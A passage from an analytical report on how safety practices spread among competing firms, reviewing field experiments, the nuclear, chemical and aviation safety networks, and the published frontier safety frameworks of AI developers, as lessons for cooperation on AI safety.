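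Having at least one informed member in the group made an uninformed manager 29 percentage points more likely to apply for the grant and 35 points more likely to apply for the savings product. Informing 80 percent of a group worked no better than informing half. The researchers then divided the groups by how many fellow members the managers named as competitors.

| Effect of an informed group member on applications | Groups with fewer competitors | Groups with more competitors |
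|---|---|---|
| Grant for the firm | +41 points | +20 points |
| Savings product for the manager | +34 points | +36 points |

Competition between managers reduced the spread of news about the grant by 21 points (95 percent interval about 8 to 35). It had no clear effect on news about the savings product. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small reduction, but the difference between the two products is larger than chance would usually produce. This suggests that managers withheld information that could help a rival's business, because news of both products would have spread less if competing managers had simply talked less.

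These firms were small and had many competitors outside their group, so a grant to any one rival could do them little damage. Even so, rivalry halved the spread of the news. The effect may well be stronger among half a dozen frontier labs, where one lab's advance can lose another a large contract. But rivals still shared some of the news, and the more competitive groups didn't gain significantly less from the meetings overall. Firms in the same business may withhold some things from each other and still give each other better advice than strangers could.

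In *It takes two*, Hardy and McCasland (2021) found a sharper effect among garment makers in a Ghanaian town. They invented a way of weaving decorative thread using the motor from a toy car, which was very hard to work out alone but very easy to learn from someone else. They invited 15 percent of the town's 417 garment makers to learn it. Those who learned it taught almost nobody at first.

Some weeks later the researchers began ordering garments made with the technique. They placed the orders in waves, chose the recipients at random, and gave no owner more than one order. An untrained owner who got an order had to learn the technique from a trained owner or turn the work down. Trained owners who had received an order taught about five times as many peers as those who had not.

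Owners still waiting for an order probably taught less because each order that a rival could not fill left more work for later waves. Once an owner had her own order, she could not get another, so she lost nothing if a rival succeeded. In an earlier draft of the paper, Hardy and McCasland test other explanations. Owners with orders were no more likely than other trained owners to say they could do the weaving, so practice had not made them better teachers. Teaching also rose as soon as an owner received an order, whatever its size, and stayed high after she had finished it. This is hard to explain if owners taught only because they were working on an order at the time.

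The experiment made rivalry unusually stark because a single buyer placed all the orders and had a limited number to give. Before the experiment, garment makers who competed directly were more likely to have taught one another, presumably because they had other things in common. For the technique that the researchers introduced at random, this relationship disappeared. Frequent exchange between close rivals outside an experiment is therefore weak evidence that rivalry does not hinder sharing, and the same caution applies to AI companies that share staff, suppliers and research interests.

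A recent laboratory experiment suggests that rivalry matters most at the start. Ganglmair and Holcomb (2026), in *When Goliath Shares with David*, studied pairs of competing players who take turns. On each turn a player has a new idea with probability *p* and can share it or conceal it, and concealing it ends the exchange. A player with *n* ideas, facing a rival with *m*, receives

(1 − *θ*)*v*(*n*) + *θ* max{*v*(*n*) − *v*(*m*), 0}, where *v*(*n*) = 1 − *β*ⁿ.

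The first term is the benefit of having ideas, and the second is the benefit of having more of them than the rival. The number *θ* measures how intense the competition is, and *β*, between 0 and 1, makes each extra idea worth less than the one before. If both players expect the exchange to continue, sharing the next idea is worthwhile whenever *pβ* is at least *θ*, regardless of how many ideas they already have.

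An exchange is harder to start when one player has a stock of ideas, the other has none, and the leader must share the whole stock to begin. With illustrative values of *β* = 0.8, *p* = 0.9 and *θ* = 0.3, *pβ* is 0.72, so an exchange that is under way should continue. A leader with four ideas gets 0.598 from sharing them and 0.590 from concealing them, so sharing is slightly better. A leader with five ideas gets 0.618 from sharing and 0.672 from concealing, so the exchange never begins.

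The players behaved much as the model predicts. When the leader's advantage was too large for sharing to be worthwhile, the proportion of leaders who made the first move fell from 94.7 to 64.4 percent. Players who were generally reluctant to share accounted for most of the fall. Once an exchange had begun, the size of the original advantage did not predict who would break it off, but players' expectations about whether the other would reciprocate did.

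Ganglmair and Holcomb recommend pilot projects and disclosure in stages for partnerships between unequal firms. A frontier lab with much better safety methods than its rivals could likewise start by sharing one small test rather than its whole programme. But the game leaves out some difficulties a real lab would face. Players in the game cannot pass off a worthless idea as a good one, and a real company may not learn for years whether what it received was useful.

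Payment can also make people more willing to teach. In *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication* (2019), BenYishay and Mobarak asked farmers in Malawi to teach others a new method and offered some of them a small reward. Hardy and McCasland cite the experiment as showing that rewards tied to performance increased sharing. A small reward may be enough for farmers because teaching mainly takes time. Hardy and McCasland point out that small farmers tend to eat what they grow or sell crops that trade over a wide area, so a neighbour's better harvest does them little harm. An AI lab that feared losing customers would want a much larger reward.

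### Seeing a practice at work

Other experiments help show how much contact a practice needs to spread. Fafchamps and Quinn (2018), in *Networks and Manufacturing Firms in Africa*, brought managers together more briefly than Cai and Szeidl did. They ran competitions in Ethiopia, Tanzania and Zambia in which young people presented business plans to established manufacturers. The sample was 337 managers, according to *Generating Social Connections for Better Business Practices Among Firms*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials on poverty.

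Managers drew cards from a bag to determine whether they would join a judging committee, usually of five or six, or score written business plans alone. A committee typically met three times and had to agree on a ranking. The managers who worked alone served as a control group, since they saw the same kind of plans without meeting anyone. The researchers deliberately mixed managers from different sectors, so rivalry should not have stopped them from talking.

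Committee members remembered one another, and some spoke again afterwards. But registering for value-added tax and having a bank current account were the only business practices the researchers tracked that spread. Fafchamps and Quinn had not expected much from so little contact. All three countries were changing their tax laws at the time, which would have made registration an obvious topic. Both practices are also administrative steps that a manager can complete without changing how anyone works, so they resemble publishing a safety policy more than running months of tests.

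The managers in Nanchang met four times as often and toured one another's firms, which may be why their management practices changed. But the firms and countries differed too, so the comparison can't establish that the visits caused the change. *Social Learning among Urban Manufacturing Firms* (Chaurey, Nayyar and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from 505 small leather-goods firms in and around Dhaka, Bangladesh. Most used stitching machines whose motors run even when the needle is still. A servo motor runs only when the needle moves and uses about 71 percent less electricity. Fitting one takes 20 minutes, but 45 percent of the firms did not know they could put one on an existing machine.

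The researchers randomly divided the firms into three groups. One watched a five-minute video about the motors. Another watched the video, had a servo motor installed and received monthly reports comparing its electricity use with that of an old motor. The third group received nothing. The researchers then studied firms near those with a new motor. Firms in crowded districts are more likely to have such a neighbour and may differ in other ways, so the researchers simulated the random assignment 1,000 times to calculate each firm's likelihood of having one. They then compared firms with and without such a neighbour that had the same likelihood of having one.

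Having a demonstration firm within 500 metres made a firm 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to adopt a servo motor. Watching the video raised adoption by only 9 to 10 points. Firms with more demonstrators nearby were more likely to adopt. Having a demonstrator among a manager's business contacts led to conversations about the motors but had no clear effect on adoption. Chaurey and colleagues conclude that managers may need to see the motor running. This would fit the failure of group calls in the American addiction clinics, where participants could only listen. But the researchers did not track visits between firms, and few managers listed contacts who were in the study, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect of conversation.

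The managers who copied their neighbours did not gain a better idea of how much electricity the motors saved. They seem to have trusted the example without learning much about why it worked. That does little harm with a motor that works the same way in every factory, but a lab that copied a safety test without understanding it could easily apply it to a model it didn't suit.

Rivalry did not prevent this spread. Shoemakers learned from other shoemakers and bag makers from other bag makers, although they sold mostly in the domestic market and so probably competed. Unlike the Ghanaian weaving technique, the motor was already on sale to everyone. It saved a firm only about 90 taka (90 cents) a month per machine, so a manager gave up little advantage by showing it to a neighbour. A published safety test resembles the motor in these respects, while a training method that also improves the product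 resembles the weaving technique.

### Resistance inside the firm

A manager who is convinced by a demonstration still has to persuade the staff. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial among football makers in Sialkot, a Pakistani city whose roughly 135 producers made about 40 percent of the world's footballs. Workers use metal dies to cut pentagons from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers designed a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet and gave it to a random subset of the firms. After 15 months, few firms had adopted it, although by a conservative estimate it would cut total costs by about 1 percent, a worthwhile saving for nearly all of them.

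Atkin and colleagues suspected that the way firms paid their workers discouraged adoption. Most firms paid cutters and printers by the piece. The new die slowed these workers down at first, and the savings on material went to the owner. In a second experiment, among firms that already had the die, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer per firm roughly a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use it. According to Atkin and colleagues, this significantly increased adoption, although the sum was small for the firm. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* adds that workers' and managers' ability, firm size and product quality did not explain which firms adopted the die.

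The Dhaka motors spread without such payment, and employees there had no reason to object. Managers reported that their workers rated the motors 4.76 out of 5 overall. This difference matters for a network of AI developers because the people who attend its meetings will often be safety staff, while the people who must wait for a test to finish may be engineers whose bonuses and reputations depend on releasing a model. If so, even a perfect demonstration could fail for the same reason the new die did. A lab could reduce this resistance without its competitors' help by changing what it rewards.

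An experiment in India tracked new practices over a much longer period. Between 2008 and 2010, Bloom and colleagues had consultants teach modern management to textile firms. The experiment involved 28 plants in 17 firms, and Cai and Szeidl cite a productivity gain of 17 percent. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports on a return visit nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of their new practices but still used many more than the control plants. The most common explanations were that managers had left and directors had too little time.

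Few of the practices had spread to other firms in the study, but many had spread to other plants in the same firm. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's trial database, these sister plants eventually used good practices about as much as the plants the consultants had helped. An owner with several plants gains when one copies another, and can order the copying. A competitor has to find out about the practice first, and nobody had arranged for these firms to visit one another. The study therefore shows how little may spread between firms without a network, but it didn't test how much a network would have added.

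### Practices that protect other people

Nearly all the practices in these experiments benefited the firm or farmer that adopted them, by raising sales, saving material or improving a harvest. Many AI safety practices, however, mainly protect people outside the company. This difference is the greatest obstacle to applying the results to frontier labs, and it affects adoption and sharing in opposite ways.

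The experiments probably overstate how easily safety practices would be adopted. The servo motor is the closest example to a safety practice, because using less electricity also reduces carbon emissions, which benefits everyone. But the motor costs 4,600 taka and saves 90 taka a month, so it pays for itself in a little over four years, and Chaurey and colleagues assume that it lasts for ten. If it saved the owner only 20 taka a month and the rest of its benefit went to the public, the owner would save 2,400 taka over ten years, which is 2,200 less than the motor costs. A profit-seeking owner would then have no reason to buy one, however well a neighbour demonstrated it.

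A subsidy could give firms a reason to adopt a technology, and peer learning would then make the subsidy more effective. According to IPA's *Social Learning and Technology Adoption*, each dollar a government spent on the motors would produce an estimated $5.14 in social benefits, about a third of that from neighbours copying the firms that received motors. Similarly, if rules or customer demands gave AI companies a reason to adopt a safety practice, a demonstration network might increase adoption by helping companies learn how to comply.

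The experiments may also overstate how hard it is to get competitors to share. The Ghanaian garment makers and the managers in Nanchang withheld knowledge that would have earned a competitor money. A test for whether a model can help someone build a weapon would earn a rival little, so news of it might spread as freely as news of the savings product did in Nanchang. But the labs that heard about the test would have little money to gain by using it, unlike the managers who applied for the savings product.

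## Long-running safety networks in nuclear power, chemicals and aviation

Safety networks in nuclear power, chemicals and aviation have spent decades promoting practices that largely protect people outside the company, so they are a closer match for AI safety than efforts to spread efficient motors or better personnel management. But the evidence about them is weaker, because nobody randomly assigned companies to join. All three networks also began after disasters. American nuclear operators founded theirs after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, chemical companies after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the airline industry after a run of crashes in the mid-1990s. Regulators, customers and managers were reacting to the same disasters, so much of the improvement that followed might have happened without the networks.

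### Nuclear power: peer review with a regulator behind it

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) periodically evaluates how well and how safely American nuclear plants run. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes INPO's peer review as highly critical but private. The chief executives of the companies that own the plants meet several times a year. They must attend the meeting on INPO's evaluations, so an executive whose plant has done badly can't leave the matter to a safety manager.

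INPO resembles an audit scheme more than most demonstration networks do, because it judges its members. But it answers to the industry, not the public. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* described INPO's board as made up of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of the utilities that INPO evaluates.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees the plants, backs up INPO. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that INPO had twice chosen to give the NRC its own assessment of a member. The NRC then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. In 1990, two members of Congress asked for a review of this relationship. The reply from the congressional audit office, GAO (1991), records the legislators' view that INPO's evaluations could supplement the NRC's own work. INPO and the NRC have remained close, and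 INPO helped prepare the American government's latest report under an international safety treaty, NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

Insurers may also put pressure on plant owners. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who speaks for INPO, lists the insurer Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited among the organizations that have helped the industry improve. Unlike a visiting colleague, an insurer that knows a plant is badly run can charge its owner more or refuse cover.

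According to King and Lenox, Joseph Rees concluded in his 1994 book on INPO that it was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. A history of one organization can show how pressure reached a badly run plant and how its managers responded, but not how safe the plants would have been without INPO. Every American nuclear station takes part, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC regulated all of them throughout. Place credits the utilities' own staff with most of the industry's progress.

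People who know INPO also disagree about why it works. Claims Journal attributes its success to private criticism and the involvement of chief executives, and plays down federal authority and penalties. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the publication that he always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear units in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. Since Morris was responsible for both, the comparison suggests that INPO may have kept him better informed about the nuclear units. But he had good reason to watch them more closely with or without INPO, because a nuclear unit can do far more damage than a coal-fired one and has its own federal regulator.

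Rees gave more weight to the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He also pointed out that the nuclear industry had few companies and that government regulation limited competition between them. Executives' recollections can't settle the matter, because a regulator seldom has to carry out a threat that everyone takes seriously, and managers may remember the meetings but not the threat. Frontier labs are also few, but they compete far harder than regulated utilities did, so they would have more to lose by admitting a weakness to rivals.

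### Responsible Care and pollution

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, relied on gentler pressure. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989. Over that decade, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation.

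Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes set out areas to work on but not how much companies had to achieve. For example, a company could meet the code requiring continuing reductions in waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association also held thousands of meetings and other forums a year for members to discuss problems and learn from one another. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the codes.

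King and Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme using the reports that American plants must file on their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox divided the amount of each chemical by the smallest spill that a company must report to the government. Adding up pounds alone would have counted a pound of food colouring the same as a pound of phosgene, a chemical weapon. With this weighting, a hundred pounds of arsenic, which has a threshold of one pound, counts as 100, while a hundred pounds of isopropyl alcohol, which has a threshold of 5,000 pounds, counts as 0.02.

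They then calculated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in that year:

*E*\* = α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*²,

where *s* is the plant's size and the other terms come from the data for that branch and year. A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus *E*\*, on a standardized scale. A company's score is the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

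Companies with worse scores were more likely to join the programme, as the theory of adverse selection predicts, although they also had the most to gain from its advice. But King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left to protect their reputations.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in relative emissions grew by 0.045 a year, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.02 to 0.07. Over six years, that is roughly a third of the standard deviation among companies. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, that test could estimate the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

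A second analysis used the years before the programme as a baseline, much like the difference-in-differences example in the first section. Before 1990, members of the association and other companies reduced their emissions at about the same pace. Afterwards, the non-members' yearly reduction grew by 10.8 percentage points and the members' by only 1.7. The estimated effect of the programme is therefore

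1.7 − 10.8 = −9.1 percentage points a year,

with an interval of about −16.5 to −1.7.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement. King and Lenox are more cautious, suggesting that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by directing public attention to companies outside it. This would make the programme look worse than it was. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Still, the data are fairly strong evidence against a large advantage for members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could easily have mistaken this trend for an effect of the programme.

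Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's reply that it had already changed the programme by replacing the old codes with a modern management system and adding a security programme that required outside verification. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency.

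### More pollution but fewer accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report opposite results for pollution and accidents. Their pollution estimates cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and are even less favourable to Responsible Care than King and Lenox's. Plants whose owners took part released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so participating owners' plants were in effect about four years behind.

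Dirtier companies tended to join, so the two economists had to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the kind of company that joined. They predicted membership using *instrumental variables*, facts that should not otherwise affect a plant's own pollution, such as the characteristics of its owner's other plants and whether the owner had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. The method fails if these facts are related to pollution in some other way. For example, long-standing members of the association may own older plants.

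To estimate Responsible Care's effect on accidents, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a different instrument, a company's share of a particular group of hazardous air pollutants. The law required companies to control these pollutants whether or not they joined Responsible Care. A company with a large share had to make many of the reductions anyway, so the program's pollution code cost it little extra, and the good publicity should have made joining worthwhile. The share should not directly affect accidents, because the equipment that burns or absorbs fumes before they leave a plant does little to prevent falls or explosions inside it.

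The study counted 304 accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, each of which killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, but the statistical model implies that they would have had many more without the programme. The table gives the yearly chance of an accident at a plant.

| Type of accident | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members, estimated without Responsible Care |
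|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable accidents | 1.12% | 1.59% | 4.31% |
| Leaks, fires, explosions and accidents linked to breaches of the codes | 0.74% | 1.19% | 6.70% |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41% | 0.57% | 1.10% |

With the programme, the model predicts a rate of 1.32 percent for all accidents at member plants, so the estimated reduction is 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. There are several reasons to doubt that a programme without penalties achieved so large a reduction. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. The figures in the last column also can't all be right, because accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first but have a higher predicted rate. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated each row separately, and both results evidently have a lot of error.

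Another method, which compared member plants with non-member plants with similar measured characteristics, estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Neither method is clearly better, because matching can't account for unmeasured differences. The programme probably prevented some accidents in its early years, but the true reduction could easily be a quarter of the headline estimate.

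The effect may also have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly its early adopters, or that the rest of the industry caught up by learning from members. If the second explanation is right, the programme also made non-members safer, and comparing them with members would miss that benefit.

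According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, the same network might reduce accidents but not pollution because the costs and benefits to companies differ. An accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and workers have their own reasons to want a safe plant. Managers can prevent some accidents just by being attentive, and the programme directed attention to safety by making chief executives sign reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution, by contrast, often requires expensive new equipment. The law did not restrict some of the chemicals, so a company might gain nothing by releasing less of them.

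This explanation fits the experiments with small firms, where peers spread practices that benefited the adopter. It also provides a rough way to sort AI safety practices by who benefits. Stopping intruders from stealing model weights protects a lab's own business, so companies may need little more than a good example to do it. When a lab delays a release to look for ways its model could help a terrorist, most of the benefit goes to other people, but the lab bears the burden of the delay.

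### Adding outside certification

Responsible Care had trouble showing that members did what they had promised. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organization, telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced a form of peer review, in which people from other companies looked at how a member was applying the codes. When the campaigners repeated their survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information. Li and colleagues find this unsurprising because the peer reviewers did not audit companies or look for breaches of regulations.

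The association approved a stricter system in 2002. From 2005, each member had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor, first by the end of 2007 and then every three years. Many critics had asked for independent certification. According to a government report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise.

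Later studies give little support to that view. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared member and non-member plants before and after the change. It covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

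These studies may have missed part of the effect. Members knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, so any company that prepared early would have improved during the period the researchers counted as before certification. Still, there was no sign of the large improvement reformers hoped for in either outcome or either set of plants.

One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, and a company can have an excellent procedure for setting pollution targets but still set easy ones. Similarly, in the SafeCare trial in Tanzania, clinics that scored better on an assessor's standards did not treat patients any better. If auditors ever certify frontier labs, it will matter a great deal whether they check the tests a lab runs on its models or just that it has a process for testing them.

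### How airlines share safety data

Rival companies in aviation cooperate on safety at a much larger scale. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brings together airlines, aircraft manufacturers, unions and government bodies, including the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Government and industry set it up in 1997, after 13 major fatal accidents had killed 841 people in 30 months, to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80 percent in ten years. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) published an account of CAST's first decade by Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who had taken part.

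Unlike a hospital collaborative, which starts from a practice that already works, CAST starts by studying accidents. Its first team studied crashes in which a crew had flown a controllable aircraft into the ground. The team reconstructed ten of them, listed everything that had gone wrong, proposed 106 remedies and scored each on how effective it was likely to be. A second team assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, quick enough, free of lengthy rule-making and acceptable to the public, and ended up with eight projects. Later teams did the same for landing accidents, loss of control, turbulence and runway collisions. By October 2007 CAST had developed 65 projects and completed 40.

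Membership is voluntary, but the people on the executive committee have the authority to commit their organizations. Once they agree on a project, each expects the others to carry it out. They can speak frankly because discussions are confidential and nobody may pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission.

Since 2007 a second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), has pooled safety data so that analysts can find dangers before they cause a crash. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), ASIAS included 46 scheduled airlines and drew data from operators responsible for 99 percent of American commercial airline operations. Staff from airlines, unions and manufacturers also meet twice a year at Infoshare, which began with a handful of operators and grew to more than 800 people.

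The FAA gives an example of the data leading to action. Many airliners have a system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Pilots' voluntary reports showed that it sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that crews were starting to take it less seriously. ASIAS analysts worked out what caused the false alarms, CAST adopted two measures to reduce them, and pilots then reported fewer. This pattern would have been hard for any single airline to see in its own flights.

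Nearly all airlines take part even though they compete for the same passengers, and the theory set out earlier offers some reasons. A crash frightens every airline's customers, and an airline gains little commercially by keeping quiet about a faulty warning. Staff can also report honest mistakes without fear of punishment, although the FAA still takes legal action over reckless or deliberate violations. The government is still strengthening these protections. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October 2026 order that protects certain safety information from industry groups to encourage voluntary reporting.

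### What the fall in fatality risk can show

Officials often sum up CAST's success as an 83 percent reduction, but they differ on what fell and how much of the fall to credit to CAST. The FAA writes that fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008, and credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". ASIAS's *History* says that in 2007 CAST reported an 83 percent fall in the fatal accident rate. *Pioneering partnership celebrates 15 years advancing aviation safety*, published by MITRE, which analyses the data for ASIAS, quotes its programme manager as saying that CAST itself reduced the risk by 83 percent.

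Matthews gives a lower figure, 73 percent by the autumn of 2007. To calculate it, CAST's analysts scored each past accident for severity, estimated how much each safety project would have reduced the risk of that accident, and tracked how far airlines had carried out the project.

Suppose the records contain one crash with a severity of 1 and another with a severity of 0.5, and experts believe that a new training course would have had a 60 percent chance of preventing the first and a 20 percent chance of preventing the second. If every airline adopts the course, the estimated reduction in risk is

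(0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ 1.5 = 47 percent.

If airlines with half of all flights adopt it, the figure is about 23 percent. (These numbers are invented.) This calculation is a sensible way to decide which project to fund first, but it multiplies adoption by expert opinion, so the result would be the same even if the course turned out to be useless. Some of the people who made the estimates worked for the organizations that had carried out the projects.

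The FAA reports that deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 percent over about 20 years. Nobody can say how much of this was due to CAST, because virtually the whole American industry belonged to it, which left no comparable group of airlines outside it. Foreign airlines aren't a clean comparison either, because China committed to 27 of CAST's measures and more than 12,000 pilots in the Americas received training that came from CAST's work.

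The choice of baseline may also exaggerate the improvement. CAST measured its early progress against accidents from 1987 to 1996, and about a quarter of that period falls within the run of crashes that led to its creation. After a few unusually bad years, there would probably have been fewer accidents even if nothing had changed.

The small number of accidents adds to the uncertainty. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) records 65 accidents over 23 years, with a combined fatality risk equal to 13.9 full planeloads, or about six a decade. If each planeload were a single crash with no survivors, chance alone would often double or halve the total between decades, for example from four to eight. A fall of more than 80 percent is harder to attribute to luck, but luck may account for part of it.

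Better evidence would come from comparing airlines that adopted a measure early with those that adopted it later, or accidents that a project targeted with those it did not. Matthews comes closest to this, reporting that turbulence accidents appeared to fall after CAST's turbulence projects began in 2003. Like Keystone, this comparison has no control group, but it does connect a particular project with the harm it was meant to reduce.

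### Warnings that nobody acted on

Data sharing did not prevent a collision in January 2025 between an American Airlines flight and an Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed 67 people. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates accidents, reports in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that data had already shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. The FAA did not analyse these data adequately or act on them in time, nor did it act on recommendations from local controllers. The NTSB found that the probable cause included the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path.

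ASIAS had already begun a study of midair collision risk in 2008. The failure was in how available information was used, and the regulator that is supposed to make the voluntary system work was partly responsible.

The other aircraft belonged to the Army, which took little part in sharing safety information. The Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports and made limited use of safety reporting systems. FedScoop reports that the Army was unaware of some of the risks around the airport. Yet the Department of Defense, which includes the Army, had been a member of CAST since CAST's early days. The department's membership did not ensure that helicopter crews reported problems or heard about them. A large AI company could have the same difficulty if its safety team attended every network meeting while another team released products without consulting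 the safety team.

### How networks treat laggards

All three industries put pressure on members that fall behind, though with varying force. INPO reports a plant's failings to its chief executive and has gone to the regulator when that was not enough. FAA inspectors check whether airlines have considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identify. The FAA may monitor an airline more closely if it has not done so, and can ground it if it won't or can't obey the law.

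Responsible Care mostly offered help. The association contacted members whose progress seemed slow, and executives of leading firms urged less diligent ones to follow the codes. King and Lenox cite a 1995 study of 16 plants by Nash and Howard, which found that Responsible Care most influenced firms that already had some environmental programme, and that information flowed more easily among these more advanced firms. The advice seems to have reached companies that were already looking for it, although those with the worst records in principle had the most to learn.

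Companies with high relative emissions tended to improve faster the following year, but King and Lenox warn that this may be little more than chance. Chance may also explain some of the progress of the Ethiopian hospitals that started with poor results.

### Do networks need sanctions?

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose explicit sanctions. Outsiders have no competitive reason to spare or punish a company, but they must be well informed to know which companies deserve sanctions. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, on Responsible Care in Australia, similarly argues that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone can compel the minority that would otherwise free-ride.

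The contrast between INPO and Responsible Care supports this idea, but two cases can't prove it. The industries also differed in the number of companies, the strength of competition and the kind of harm they could cause. CAST doesn't settle the question either, because the regulator is a member of the team.

Several cases count against the claim that networks work only with sanctions. The hospitals in the surfactant trial and the firms in Nanchang faced no penalty for ignoring their peers, yet many changed their practices. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents in the years when it had neither auditors nor penalties. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a different kind of incentive in Mexico, where a programme lets companies certified as clean delay inspections and possible fines.

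Studies of other voluntary environmental programmes have had mixed results. Li and colleagues' 2014 review cites several that found the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 program, launched in 1991, reduced pollution, and others that found it did not. Two studies found that plants independently certified under ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, improved their performance. That is a better record than Responsible Care certification has, but plants choose whether to seek ISO certification, and those that do may already have been improving.

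The disagreement is easier to understand if the need for sanctions depends on who benefits from a practice. Suppose a practice costs a company 10 and saves it 12. A good demonstration may be enough, because the company only has to learn that the practice pays. If the practice saves the company just 4 and the other benefits go to the public, the company loses 6 by adopting it. A penalty *F* for not adopting it, which the company expects to pay with probability *q*, changes the decision only if

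*qF* > 10 − 4 = 6.

Suppose a company gains 6 units by breaking a safety rule. If inspectors catch three in ten offenders, the penalty has to exceed 20 units to deter the company, but if they catch six in ten, it only needs to exceed 10. Better inspection can therefore substitute for harsher punishment, and a network can help with inspection because experienced peers know where to look. INPO's evaluators could recognize a badly run control room, and the NRC could close the plant. Responsible Care's auditors could recognize a missing procedure, but a company with high emissions had little to fear from them if its paperwork was in order.

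## AI developers' published safety policies, scored and compared

Outsiders can read what a company has promised in its frontier safety framework but can seldom check what the company does, a weakness shared by the codes of Responsible Care. Frontier safety frameworks are still the AI safety practice whose spread is easiest to trace, because developers publish them and METR has counted them.

### From one framework to twelve

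METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year, the earliest date in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. Its count had risen to twelve by March 2025 and was still twelve in December 2025.

The Seoul summit is the most obvious cause of the jump. Companies that signed the pledge there in May 2024 agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. By March 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of which had signed the pledge. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

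However, this pattern could have appeared even if the pledge changed nobody's plans, because companies that already meant to publish a framework lost nothing by signing and the others had reason not to sign. Also, only 12 of the 20 signatories (60 percent) had published the kind of framework they promised. Six had published no framework, and METR lists two that published something different. IBM summarized its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on devices.

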